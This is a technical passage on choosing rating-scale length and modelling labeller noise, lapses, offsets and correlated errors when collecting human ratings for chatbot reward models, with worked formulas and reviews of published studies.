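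Suppose that answers to any two items on a questionnaire would have a correlation of 0.5 on an unlimited scale, and that the attitude and the noise both follow bell curves. If each item has only two options, split at the middle, the correlation falls to 0.33. The reliability r of a 30-item total falls only from 0.97 to 0.94, but getting back to 0.97 would take twice as many two-option items. A team that pays for each rating should therefore look at r/(1 − r), which halves, instead of r.

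The studies also differ in how far apart the rated items were. Preston and Colman's respondents chose their own shop or restaurant, and the most critical third gave it 25 or less out of 100 while the most satisfied third gave it more than 80. Their best reliability implies a range-to-noise ratio of about 7, for which the 10% rule gives 13 options. For chatbot answers at a ratio of 1.5, the same rule gives three. A recommendation of seven options for restaurants therefore can't be applied to chatbot answers without knowing the ratio.

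Researchers also disagree about whether consistent distinctions are worth recording. Viswanathan and Sudman (1992), in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses*, argue that a scale can draw out finer distinctions than people use when choosing. Someone who thinks of cereals as high or low in calories might still reliably separate five levels on a form that offers them. The researchers first had people sort products to see how many categories they used for each attribute. Other people then rated the products and used fewer scale points for the attributes with fewer categories. A repeat of the rating study gave the same result.

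This is a serious objection to relying on reliability alone, but a labelling team can test it by showing labellers pairs of responses, one earlier rated 4 and the other 5, and asking which is better. If labellers choose the response rated 5 no more often than chance, the distinction has no value for a reward model.

### Round numbers, unused options and labels

*Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), a thesis on evaluating search engines, reports that assessors used the full range of a 100-level relevance scale but sometimes preferred multiples of ten. Even a labeller who uses only the multiples of ten from 0 to 100 has 11 options, and rounding to them adds only 2% to the noise variance at A/σ = 3. A labeller who uses only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 has five options, and rounding adds 12%. When labellers round, the analyst should treat a 70 as a range of values and not read much into the gap between 70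 and 71.

Labellers also differ in which options they leave out. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of expert ratings of aesthetics, one annotator gave a 1 or a 5 on a five-point scale 10% of the time and another did so 81% of the time. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. A 5 covers a much wider range of quality when it comes from an annotator who favours 1s and 5s. Pooling raw scores from both kinds of annotator adds noise that changing M can't remove, but estimating separate thresholds for each labeller can reduce it.

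The numbers and words printed on the scale also move the thresholds. Jo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10 with the same words at the ends. The negative numbers made the low end seem to mean the opposite of the attribute instead of its absence. In their own tests, language models were also sensitive to such changes, so a team using AI labellers can't assume their scores carry over from one scale to another.

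One compromise is a fine scale with a few labels. The video study *Banding vs. Quality* (2022) used a 0–100 scale with the evenly spaced labels "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". It reports that observers generally prefer this to a discrete scale. People can see from the labels where the thresholds should be and use the points between them to record smaller differences.

Preston and Colman's respondents rated the shortest scales as the quickest to use, but the speed ratings fell only from 87 to 84 between two options and seven. The larger drop came with 11 and 101 options. These ratings record respondents' impressions, and a team needs measured times to apply the break-even points for longer scales.

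### Comparisons on text, search results and video

*Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) reports that Microsoft used ratings on a 100-point slider to decide whether to release translation systems, while Google used a five-point scale for the same task.

*Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP* (Belz and Kow, 2011) is the most careful comparison on generated text, but it is small. Separate groups rated weather forecasts and image descriptions on either a seven-point scale or an unmarked line that the software converted to 0–100, with 22 raters per group for the forecasts and 8 for the descriptions. The number of significant differences found between systems was slightly higher with the line in three of four comparisons, for example 26 against 23 for the readability of forecasts. For the descriptions, ratings on both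 scales predicted about equally well how often other people could identify the correct image.

Belz and Kow also repeated some sessions with the same raters. Single ratings had retest correlations of 0.66 and 0.70 on the seven-point scale and 0.59 and 0.67 on the line. The slightly higher seven-point correlations may not be due to the scale, because the seven-point test used forecasts and the line test used image descriptions, with different raters. The correlations imply an A/σ of 2.1 to 2.7. In that range, the fixed-noise model predicts that an unlimited scale would raise reliability by only about 0.01 over seven options, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

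Work on machine translation seems to favour the fine scale more strongly. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Graham and colleagues compared a five-point scale with a continuous 1–100 scale and attributed higher agreement to the continuous one. The abstract of Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reports that quality-control techniques made possible by the continuous scale raised labellers' agreement with themselves by up to 0.101 in kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Agreement between labellers rose by up to 0.144 when the researchers also standardised the scores. The gain therefore came at least partly from removing careless workers and differences in how people use the scale.

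*LENS* (2022), which measures how well systems simplify text, compared average scores on five-point and 0–100 scales for six sources of simplified sentences. The rankings were similar, with the same three sources on top in a slightly different order and the last two swapped. In the study by Li and colleagues, too, changing the range from 0–5 to 0–100 hardly affected a panel's reliability.

The best evidence for fine scales comes from judgements of search relevance. *On the effect of relevance scales in crowdsourcing relevance assessments* (Roitero, Maddalena and colleagues, 2021) compares judgements collected on 2, 4 and 100 levels and on an open-ended scale where people choose any positive number. Crowd workers agreed with experts to a similar degree on all the scales, but agreed with each other more on the finer ones. The finer scales also gave rankings of search engines that correlated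 better with the reference rankings. This suggests that a hundred levels did not badly confuse the workers, since confusion should have lowered their agreement with each other.

Merging existing ratings can't show whether more options make people noisier. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) reduced six-point relevance ratings to two levels and found that a split in the middle performed only slightly worse, while very strict or very lax splits did far worse. Everyone had used the six-point scale, so this comparison measures only the effect of rounding. The book says that giving different groups different scales would have been better.

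Soprano, Tapu and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnitude of Truth*, tested a scale with unlimited options. Ten crowd workers rated each of 120 political claims by entering any positive number, and the researchers compared the results with an earlier study of the same claims on six levels. With the best method of combining the numbers, accuracy and reliability were comparable to those of the six-level scale. Other methods did worse, so the open-ended scale shifted some of the difficulty from the labeller to the analyst, who had to choose how to combine the numbers.

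*Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested five-point ratings and seven-point comparisons against a reference. The five-point ratings had less scatter relative to the range that people used. But one group rated videos and the other compared them, so we can't attribute the difference to the number of points.

### A pilot with two forms

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned labellers of chatbot answers to different numbers of options and had them rate items twice. A team considering eleven options instead of five can do this with 48 labellers, assigning 24 to each form at random. The psychological study in University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019) also randomly assigned a separate group to each scale length. Each labeller rates the same 60 responses in their own random order, then rates 30 of them again a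 few days later. That makes 4,320 ratings, or 72 hours at a minute each. Both forms should have the same words at the ends and in the middle, and the software should record the time spent on each response.

The repeats show whether extra options add noise. When a labeller rates a response twice, the two impressions fall on opposite sides of any given threshold with probability σ/(√π · A), averaged over evenly spread responses. A form has M − 1 thresholds, so the average change between the two ratings is

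0.56 · (M − 1) · σ/A

If the noise is fixed, the change should be 2.5 times as large with eleven options as with five. Labellers whose ratings change by 0.4 points with five options would change them by 1.0 point with eleven. A change of 1.3 points with eleven options would mean 30% more noise.

Labellers may not use the ends of the long form, so the team should divide the average change on each form by the standard deviation of the responses' average scores, as in the range test. If the noise is fixed, this ratio is the same for both forms to within a few percent. If the ratio is clearly higher with eleven options, the extra options have added noise. By the same estimate as for the range test, 24 labellers per form give a standard error of about 7%, so an increase of 20% should be visible.

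A recent dataset shows why the team should also look at agreement between labellers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of texts on a five-point scale and rated some pairs twice, in reversed order. The two ratings differed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, which gives an A/σ of 7 to 11 by the formula above. Agreement between annotators was much weaker. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to the ICC, was between 0.33 and 0.61, which gives an A/σ of 1.2 to 2.1 if alpha is treated as a reliability. Annotators may have remembered some of their answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators. Eleven options would help to record one annotator's opinion but would hardly improve a prediction of what people in general think.

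For a reward model of people in general, the team should therefore compare the reliability of a single rating across labellers, r, and the time per rating, t. The time it takes to reach a given precision is proportional to

t · (1 − r)/r

This is a better basis for comparison than seconds per bit, because r/(1 − r) adds up over repeated ratings and bits do not. At A/σ = 1.5, the fixed-noise model predicts a reliability of about 0.41 for five options and 0.43 for eleven. If the times are 60 and 63 seconds, the formula gives nearly equal results, 86 for five options and 84 for eleven. If eleven options raised the noise by 20%, their reliability would fall to about 0.34 and the formula would give 122.

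Calculating bits from a table of counts would make the longer form seem better even if everyone rated at random. With 60 responses and 24 labellers, the result would be too high by about 0.12 bits for five options and 0.30 for eleven.

The pilot is too small to confirm a reliability gain of 0.02, but the team can calculate that gain from the rounding formula and use the pilot to check whether more options make labellers noisier. An increase in σ of about 1% cancels the benefit of going from five options to eleven at a ratio of 1.5, as does 5% at a ratio of 3 and 18% at a ratio of 6. At the ratio for chatbot answers, any increase that the pilot can detect is therefore a reason to stay with five.

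The team should decide how much precision it would give up for an easier form before it sees the results. *A Technique For Determining the Optimum Rating Scale of Opinion Measures*, an early study of opinion scales, accepted a loss equivalent to a drop in reliability from 0.91 to 0.90, which is 12% more noise variance and close to the 10% used in the rule for choosing M. If the two forms differ in precision by less than that margin, the labellers' preference can reasonably decide between them. Belz and Kow's raters strongly preferred the continuous line, and Preston and Colman's respondents rated the ten-point scale best overall.

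## When rating errors are not Gaussian

The calculations so far assume that a labeller's random errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. But labellers sometimes click without reading, they can't rate anything above the top of the scale, and one may give a 4 where another gives a 3. Some of these departures hardly affect a team's choices, while others can double the number of ratings it needs.

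### Ratings given at random

A lapse is a rating that a labeller gives without regard to the response, through inattention or a slip. Suppose that a share λ of ratings are lapses and that they land on all M options equally often. A lapse is then wrong with probability 1 − 1/M, and the error rate becomes

(1 − λ)·P + λ·(1 − 1/M)

The second term doesn't depend on A/σ, so it stays the same however widely the responses differ in quality. With λ = 10%, it is 8% for five options and 5% for two. The 5% is the minimum, since a form needs at least two options.

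The 10% figure comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short video clips and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. They reasoned that people always have some chance of error, even when the difference in reward is extreme. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the 2017 paper doesn't explain how they chose 10%, and estimates the share of random answers from the data instead.

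Lapses cost more than their share suggests if the team simply averages its ratings, because they add large errors and also pull every average towards the middle of the scale. If quality (with variance S) and lapses are both evenly spread over the range, the reliability of a single rating on a fine scale is

r = (1 − λ)²·S / (S + (1 − λ)·σ²)

With 10% lapses and A/σ = 3, reliability falls from 0.75 to 0.62, and the team needs 81% more ratings for the same precision. It needs 29% more at A/σ = 1.5 and almost four times as many at A/σ = 6. Including the lapse rate λ in the statistical model gives less weight to ratings that are far from the others, which reduces the extra ratings at A/σ = 3 from 81% to roughly 40%.

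A team that ignores lapses in its pilot will also underestimate the labellers' ratios. A labeller with a true ratio of 6 and 10% lapses appears to have a ratio of 3, so the team would choose six options by the 10% rule when the careful ratings justify eleven. In *Modelling stochastic resonance in humans*, van Boxtel (2017) similarly warns that ignoring lapses in perception experiments may lead researchers to overestimate a person's internal noise.

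Comparisons have the same problem. If the rewards of two responses differ by 6, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that labellers will almost never choose the worse response. If they lapse and guess at random on 10% of comparisons, they will choose it about 5% of the time, and fitting the model without a lapse term would give a difference of only 2.9.

Reducing lapses can save more ratings than adding options to the form. At a ratio of 3, cutting lapses from 10% to 5% reduces the number of ratings needed by about a quarter, while replacing five options with an unlimited scale reduces it by at most about a tenth. Better incentives might reduce lapses. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) models a person for whom attention takes effort, and finds that higher stakes reduce lapses and sharpen discrimination. This result is theoretical, so a team would have to test it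 on its own labellers.

### Large errors that are too common

The derivation of the error formula uses the bell curve only to get the area of a tail, Q. For another symmetric kind of noise, we can replace Q with that distribution's tail. The logistic distribution, which the Bradley–Terry model already assumes for comparisons, has a simple one. The chance of an error more than x standard deviations above zero is

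1 / (1 + exp(πx/√3))

Beyond one standard deviation, the logistic tail contains 14% of errors and the Gaussian tail 16%. Beyond three, the logistic tail contains 0.43% and the Gaussian tail 0.14%. Logistic noise therefore produces fewer moderate errors and more very large ones. The next table shows how logistic noise and lapses affect exact levels at A/σ = 3.

| Levels (M) | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise and 10% lapses | Logistic noise, same variance |
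|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 23.8% | 28.9% | 21.0% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 40.6% | 32.7% |
| 7 | 52.9% | 56.2% | 49.3% |

When A/σ is 3, logistic noise triples the two-level error rate compared with Gaussian noise, but it lowers the error rate for longer scales, where most errors come from moderate noise. Widening the spacing also reduces errors less with logistic noise. Doubling A/σ to 6 cuts the two-level error rate to about one in 50,000, compared with one in a billion with Gaussian noise.

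This difference matters to an engineer who needs very few errors, but much less to a labelling team. If quality is evenly spread, most errors come from responses near a threshold. Under these conditions, a two-option rating at a ratio of 3 is wrong 12.7% of the time with logistic noise and 13.3% with Gaussian noise. Averages of ratings are equally precise with either kind of noise, although with logistic noise the best possible estimate takes about 9% fewer ratings than the plain average to reach the same precision.

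Pooled rating errors can have heavy tails even if every labeller's noise is Gaussian. Suppose half the labellers have a σ of 0.6 and the other half 1.28, so the average variance is 1. Then 13% of the pooled errors are more than one standard deviation too high and 0.48% are more than three, almost the same as for logistic noise. In this case, the problem can be remedied by estimating σ for each labeller and giving the less noisy ones more weight.

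Skew is probably a bigger concern than heavy tails. *Interchangeability between factor analysis, logistic IRT, and normal ogive IRT* compared logistic and Gaussian models of test answers. The models agree less when the latent variable is skewed than when its tails are too heavy or too light, because in a symmetric distribution a surplus in one tail offsets a shortage in the other.

Simulations also support using the Gaussian model as a default. In *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) simulated ratings with logistic, flat, two-humped and one-sided noise, then analysed them with a model that assumes Gaussian noise. They concluded that the model is fairly robust to such violations and still better than averaging the raw ratings.

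A team can check whether the Gaussian assumption affects its results by refitting the model with a t-distribution, whose tail weight is adjustable. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) uses the t-distribution because outliers affect it less. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* keeps the Gaussian as the default and uses the t-distribution as a check. If the estimated qualities hardly change, the team can keep the simpler Gaussian model.

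### The ends of the scale

A labeller who thinks a response deserves more than 5 out of 5 can only give it a 5. With five options and A/σ = 3, the standard deviation of ratings is 0.87 points for a response in the middle of the range and 0.54 points for one in the centre of the top option, although the labeller's impressions of both vary equally. Rating errors for the top response can only be downward, so its average rating is 4.69 instead of 5. A response in the centre of the fourth option averages 3.96, so the full step in quality between these two responses appears as a difference of 0.73 points.

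The error formula counts only one tail for the end levels, so it already allows for the fact that ratings cannot go past the ends of the scale. But this limit can distort calculations made from raw ratings. If most of the responses in a pilot are excellent, their repeated ratings will hardly differ because most will be at the top level, and the team will underestimate σ.

The limits on the scale make some of this pattern unavoidable. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, show that the largest possible standard deviation for a given average rating is

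√((average − lowest)·(highest − average))

On a seven-point scale from 0 to 6, the standard deviation of ratings can be as high as 3 if they average 3, but no higher than 1.66 if they average 0.5. In *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances*, Pieper and Voran (2026) analysed 16 sets of five-point ratings of speech, images and video, and found that the variance falls to zero at both ends of the scale and is fairly flat in the middle.

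Low variance at the ends of the scale has two interpretations. In *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026), true quality is the value that the average approaches as more people rate an item. An item with a true quality of 5 must then get only 5s, which leaves no room for noise at the top. In the threshold model, quality has no upper limit and the noise can be the same everywhere, but the ratings vary less at the ends because the scale stops there. Taylor and colleagues favour this second interpretation, and note that low variance at the extremes may come from the limits of the scale instead of agreement between raters. The second interpretation also suits reward models better, because developers want to know which of two excellent responses is better even if both average nearly 5.

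Ignoring the limits of the rating scale can lead to wrong conclusions about models. *Robustness of statistical methods* reports a simulation in which the measured difference between two groups shrank towards zero near the ends of the scale while the confidence interval narrowed, so the tests favoured the conclusion that the groups were equal. A team that compares two strong language models on a form where nearly everything gets a 5 could make the same mistake. Ordered probit avoids much of this error by estimating latent quality instead of averaging the ratings, but it can't distinguish between two responses that everyone rated 5.

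### Noise that depends on the response

Some responses are harder to rate than others. *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019) describes a model of video ratings that adds separate random errors for the viewer and the video. Taylor and colleagues give the example of "bridegroom" and "impaired", which both average about 4 on a seven-point scale of how masculine or feminine words seem. People agree about "impaired" but disagree about "bridegroom". A chatbot's refusal to take a political position might also divide labellers, since some would call it balanced and others evasive.

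A single σ then gives the wrong error rate for almost every response. Suppose half the responses are clear, with a σ of 0.6, and half are contentious, with a σ of 1.28. With five levels and an overall ratio of 3, the error rate is 17% for the clear responses and 45% for the contentious ones, but the formula gives 36% for both. Unequal noise affects estimates of quality much less. When Taylor and colleagues simulated items and raters with different amounts of noise, a model that assumed equal noise estimated the items' positions almost as accurately as one that didn't.

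Noise may also depend on the level of quality, separately from any growth with the range of responses in a batch, but comparisons alone can't reveal this. People need a larger change to notice a difference between stronger stimuli. *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) shows that constant noise on a compressed internal scale fits this rule exactly as well as noise that grows in proportion to the stimulus. If labellers find it hard to tell excellent responses apart, the responses may be closer together in perceived quality or the labellers' impressions may be noisier. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a team can use whichever scale makes the noise constant, as Thurstone did.

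### One labeller's 4 is another's 3

Labellers also put their thresholds in different places. With five levels and A/σ = 3, a labeller whose thresholds are all one full level too high gives the wrong rating 63% of the time, compared with 36% for a labeller with correct thresholds. But the extra errors are all in the same direction, so the team can estimate the offset and remove it.

*A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple method for removing a labeller's offset, taken from the telecommunications standard ITU-T P.913. The analyst subtracts each item's average from its ratings, averages what remains for each labeller, and subtracts that average from the labeller's ratings. With 50 ratings from a labeller, the random error in the estimated offset is about 0.14σ, which adds only 2% to the noise variance. The labellers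 should rate the same responses or get them at random, because otherwise someone who received better responses could look generous.

Li, Bampis and colleagues extended this method to labellers who differ in consistency by giving each labeller's noise its own standard deviation, υ. Their algorithm estimates item quality, the offsets and υ in turn, weighting each rating by 1/υ², and repeats until the estimates settle. On 22 public rating datasets, mostly for video, this model fitted better than plain averages and two standard procedures, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

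In one of the datasets, a software fault had scrambled the scores of four people. The standard procedure for rejecting outliers caught only three of them, because it rejects people only if their unusual scores are fairly evenly split between too high and too low. The new model estimated a very large υ for all four and therefore gave their scores little weight. It also handled people who were unreliable for only part of a session. When the researchers scrambled a growing share of ten people's scores, the other methods' error rose almost in proportion to that share, while the new model's error levelled off.

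A constant offset can't describe a labeller who uses only 1s and 5s. Dividing each labeller's scores by their standard deviation corrects for a wide or narrow spread, but Taylor and colleagues found that standardised scores still distort the distances between items when thresholds are uneven. They recommend an ordinal model with an offset for each labeller. In their simulations, the offsets improved accuracy when labellers varied more than items and didn't reduce it otherwise.

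### Do inconsistent labellers lean one way?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in preference data is systematic and leans in one direction. If so, averaging more ratings would not remove it. They analysed the chatbot ratings in PRISM and the harm ratings in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer prompts on a 100-point scale.

The researchers first looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart, and found such gaps in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the items rather than noise. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical responses, so some of the others may have deserved different scores. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs of ratings were for prompts that the researchers had judged to differ in harm.

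The other 281 pairs of ratings, for prompts with the same meaning but different wording, are more informative. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of pairs and more than 30 points apart in 17%. If the differences were Gaussian with the same 71% within 15 points, only about 3.5% would exceed 30, about a fifth of the observed share. In one case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

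Lapses in 19% of ratings, combined with a σ of 6 points, would reproduce these proportions. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains all the inconsistencies, because they also found some among annotators who passed attention checks. Sensitivity to wording is another possible cause, but it can't be distinguished from inattention using these data.

To test whether rating errors leaned in one direction, they calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator, which is the variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, divided by the variance of their ratings within random sets of prompts. Annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half.

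This number is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, although the paper's abstract presents it as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. If both halves rated equally many prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The abstract also reports that filtering changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, a figure that comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Some verdicts would change with any split, so a random split would have been a useful comparison.

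The ratio is a doubtful measure of noise because it compares ratings of different prompts. An annotator who carefully separates mild from severe self-harm prompts gets a higher ratio than one who rates them all 100. The upper end of the scale could also contribute to the correlation, since strict annotators have less room to vary, although dividing by each person's own variance partly corrects for this.

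The opposing view is that much of this variation is genuine disagreement, which a reward model should represent instead of treating as noise. Annotators who see less harm in a prompt may have different values. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that some disagreement is genuine, and that a person who prefers one response in only 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from, but they object to counting answers from people who have no opinion.

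Having labellers rate identical items twice can help to separate lenient opinions from mistakes. A permissive labeller who gives the same low score a week later probably has an opinion, whereas one who gives 10 and then 90 probably doesn't. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so the dataset can't show whether the permissive annotators were mistaken. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, which suggests that filtering wouldn't remove one demographic group, though it could remove a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Until someone tests this, a team should give less weight to labellers who contradict themselves on identical items, but not to labellers who are only lenient.

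### Reading the repeated ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeller. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats are enough to estimate a labeller's σ to within about 16%, which identifies very erratic labellers but is not precise enough to rank the others.

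The first thing to check is the distribution of differences between first and second ratings. With five options, A/σ = 3 and Gaussian noise, 1.7% of repeats differ from the first rating by three or more options. With 10% lapses, 6.0% do, so 200 repeats would contain about 12 such jumps instead of 3. The expected number depends strongly on σ. At A/σ = 1.5, Gaussian noise alone would produce jumps this large in about 15% of repeats, and all of them would count as inconsistent under the rule Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, which is a difference of three or more points on a five-point scale. It is better to fit an ordered probit model, simulate repeated ratings from it and compare the number of large jumps in the simulated and actual ratings.

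If there are too many jumps, the team can check where they occur. Jumps scattered over all labellers and responses suggest lapses. If most come from a few labellers, σ differs between people, and if most are on a few responses, those responses are ambiguous. The team can also measure lapses directly with comparisons where one response is obviously worse. The lapse rate λ is about twice the error rate on these comparisons, so 10 errors in 200 suggest a λ of 10%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

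The second check is how the spread of repeated ratings changes with quality. It is better to sort the responses by other labellers' average ratings than by the average of the two repeats, which would count a 1 followed by a 5 as a 3, so that lapses made the middle of the scale look noisy. The spread normally falls somewhat towards the ends of the scale, as it does from 0.87 to 0.54 points in the example above. A pattern that differs clearly from the fitted model's prediction suggests that the noise depends on quality or that the thresholds are wrong.

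Finally, the team should estimate each labeller's offset separately for the first and second sessions. If the offsets agree, the team can subtract them. If they don't, the labeller's standards are drifting, and one correction for the whole job would be wrong for part of it. This method can't detect an offset that all labellers share. As Li, Bampis and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every item's quality and subtracting it from every labeller's offset leaves the predicted ratings unchanged.

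## When labellers make the same errors

An offset that every labeller shares does no harm if it applies equally to every response, because a reward model uses only the differences between responses. But labellers may also all like something that only some responses have, such as a numbered list or a confident tone. This shared error pushes their ratings of the same response in the same direction. Hiring more labellers doesn't remove it, and the usual measures of agreement count it as a difference in quality.

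### Averaging with and without correlation

If N labellers rate the same response and their errors are independent, the noise in their average is σ/√N. The estimate of how many levels a given error rate allows then becomes

M = 1 + √N · (A/σ) / z

so the number of levels grows roughly as √N. With A/σ = 3 and a tolerance of 5% errors, one labeller supports two exact levels, nine support five and 36 support ten.

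Now suppose that any two labellers' errors on the same response have a correlation of ρ. The sum of N errors has a variance of Nσ² from the individual errors plus ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

This is equivalent to each error having a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the private part, so the variance of the average never falls below ρσ². The next table applies this to five exact levels at A/σ = 3.

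| Labellers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 36.3% | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| 3 | 15.5% | 18.9% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 7.5% | 13.0% | 25.1% |
| 25 | 0.01% | 3.4% | 9.6% | 23.9% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1.4% | 7.5% | 23.1% |

Even a small correlation between labellers' errors matters when there are several labellers. Nine labellers with independent errors have a combined error rate of 2%. With ρ = 0.2 the rate is 13%, and it would still be 7.5% with an unlimited number of labellers. At a tolerance of 5%, nine labellers with ρ = 0.2 can support four levels, but adding more labellers at that correlation would never be enough to support five.

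The effective number of labellers is the number of independent labellers whose average would be equally precise:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent labellers can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between labellers' errors. With ρ = 0.2, averaging nine labellers reduces error as much as averaging about 3.5 independent ones, and averaging a thousand is equivalent to averaging just under five. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose lasting biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging reduces those biases only as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while random errors shrink to 0.29 of one person's, so the average becomes much steadier from one occasion to the next but not much more accurate.

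The right value of ρ depends on what causes the errors. Lapses and slips mostly affect one labeller at a time. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) points out that the usual assumption of independent labellers requires errors to come from mistakes or inattention, not from biases related to the content. It suggests that clear coding rules help to meet this condition, because most of the remaining errors should then be random.

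### Yes-or-no votes from noisy labellers

Private noise has one advantage for teams with short scales: the vote total can distinguish levels of quality that a single vote can't. If nine labellers had no noise and the same threshold, they would all give a response the same thumbs up or thumbs down, so their votes together would carry at most one bit. With noise, the expected share of thumbs up depends on how good the response is. It is 50% for a response on the threshold, 69% for one half a σ better and 84% for one a full σ better. Dithering a coarse measuring instrument works the same way.

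McDonnell, Stocks and Abbott (2007), in *Optimal Stimulus and Noise Distributions for Information Transmission via Suprathreshold Stochastic Resonance*, analyse N identical threshold devices that receive the same signal, each with its own noise. If the signal and the noise have the same distribution and the threshold is at the signal's mean, the total number of devices that respond conveys

log₂(N + 1) − N/(2 ln 2) − (1/(N + 1)) · Σ (N + 1 − 2n) · log₂ n bits

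with the sum running from n = 2 to N. For labellers, equal variances of quality and noise mean a reliability of 0.5 and an A/σ of about 1.7, close to the estimate for chatbot answers. One vote then conveys 0.28 bits, seven convey 1.03 and nine convey 1.17. Seven noisy labellers thus convey slightly more than any number of noiseless ones who share a threshold.

McDonnell and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, for many devices and Gaussian distributions, noise works best when its standard deviation is about 0.6 times the signal's. This corresponds to an A/σ of 2.9.

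If quality follows a bell curve and has the same variance as the noise, the average of four unrounded ratings conveys ½ · log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits, almost the same as nine of these votes. Unrounded ratings are therefore the better choice unless each takes more than 2.25 times as long as a vote, which is unlikely if labellers spend most of their time reading. Shared errors hardly change this comparison because they add the same variance to both averages, and neither more votes nor finer ratings can reduce it.

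Votes with one threshold also give little information about responses far from it, just as plain comparisons give little information about pairs in which one response is much better. A team could ask some labellers whether a response is acceptable and others whether it is excellent. If it spread such thresholds evenly over the range and recorded which one each labeller used, a vote at A/σ = 3 would keep 15% of the information about a response at the very top, up from 1.5% with a single threshold in the middle. For a response in the middle of the range, the share would fall from 64% to 30%.

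*One-bit Distributed Sensing and Coding for Field Estimation in Sensor Networks* uses random thresholds in this way, so each sensor needs only a noisy comparator. *Robust Mean Estimation under Quantization* (2026) shows that the error of the average of n one-bit samples can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, as it does without rounding. However, the error also grows with the size of the two values the samples are rounded to. Labellers' personal thresholds differ, which already provides some of the needed spread in thresholds.

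Comparisons are coarse labels too, and they can be much quicker than detailed ratings. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers judged AI-written legal documents of three intended quality levels. Scoring one document against a detailed rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, and comparing two documents took 1.9 minutes. Scoring two documents therefore took about as long as making five comparisons. A single comparison favoured the document of higher intended quality 67% of the time, while a pair of rubric scores did so 54% of the time. If the lawyers' errors were independent, a majority of five comparisons would be right 79% of the time. That figure is too high if the lawyers share a preference for longer documents, as they may well do.

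### Why agreement hides shared errors

The ICC counts shared errors as differences between items. If quality has variance S, the ICC for a single rating is therefore (S + ρσ²)/(S + σ²), but only S/(S + σ²) of the rating's variance comes from quality. The next table shows the effect at A/σ = 3 and ρ = 0.2, with the number of statistically distinct strata that each reliability implies.

| Labellers | Apparent reliability | Actual reliability | Apparent strata | Actual strata |
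|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.94 | Unlimited | 5.5 |

The distortion is small for one labeller but grows with the size of the panel. With nine labellers, the team would think it could separate eight grades of response, but it could actually separate only four or five. The earlier estimate of A/σ for chatbot answers could be too high for the same reason. If a fifth of the error variance in the MT-Bench ratings were shared between labellers, the ratio would be 1.1 instead of 1.5.

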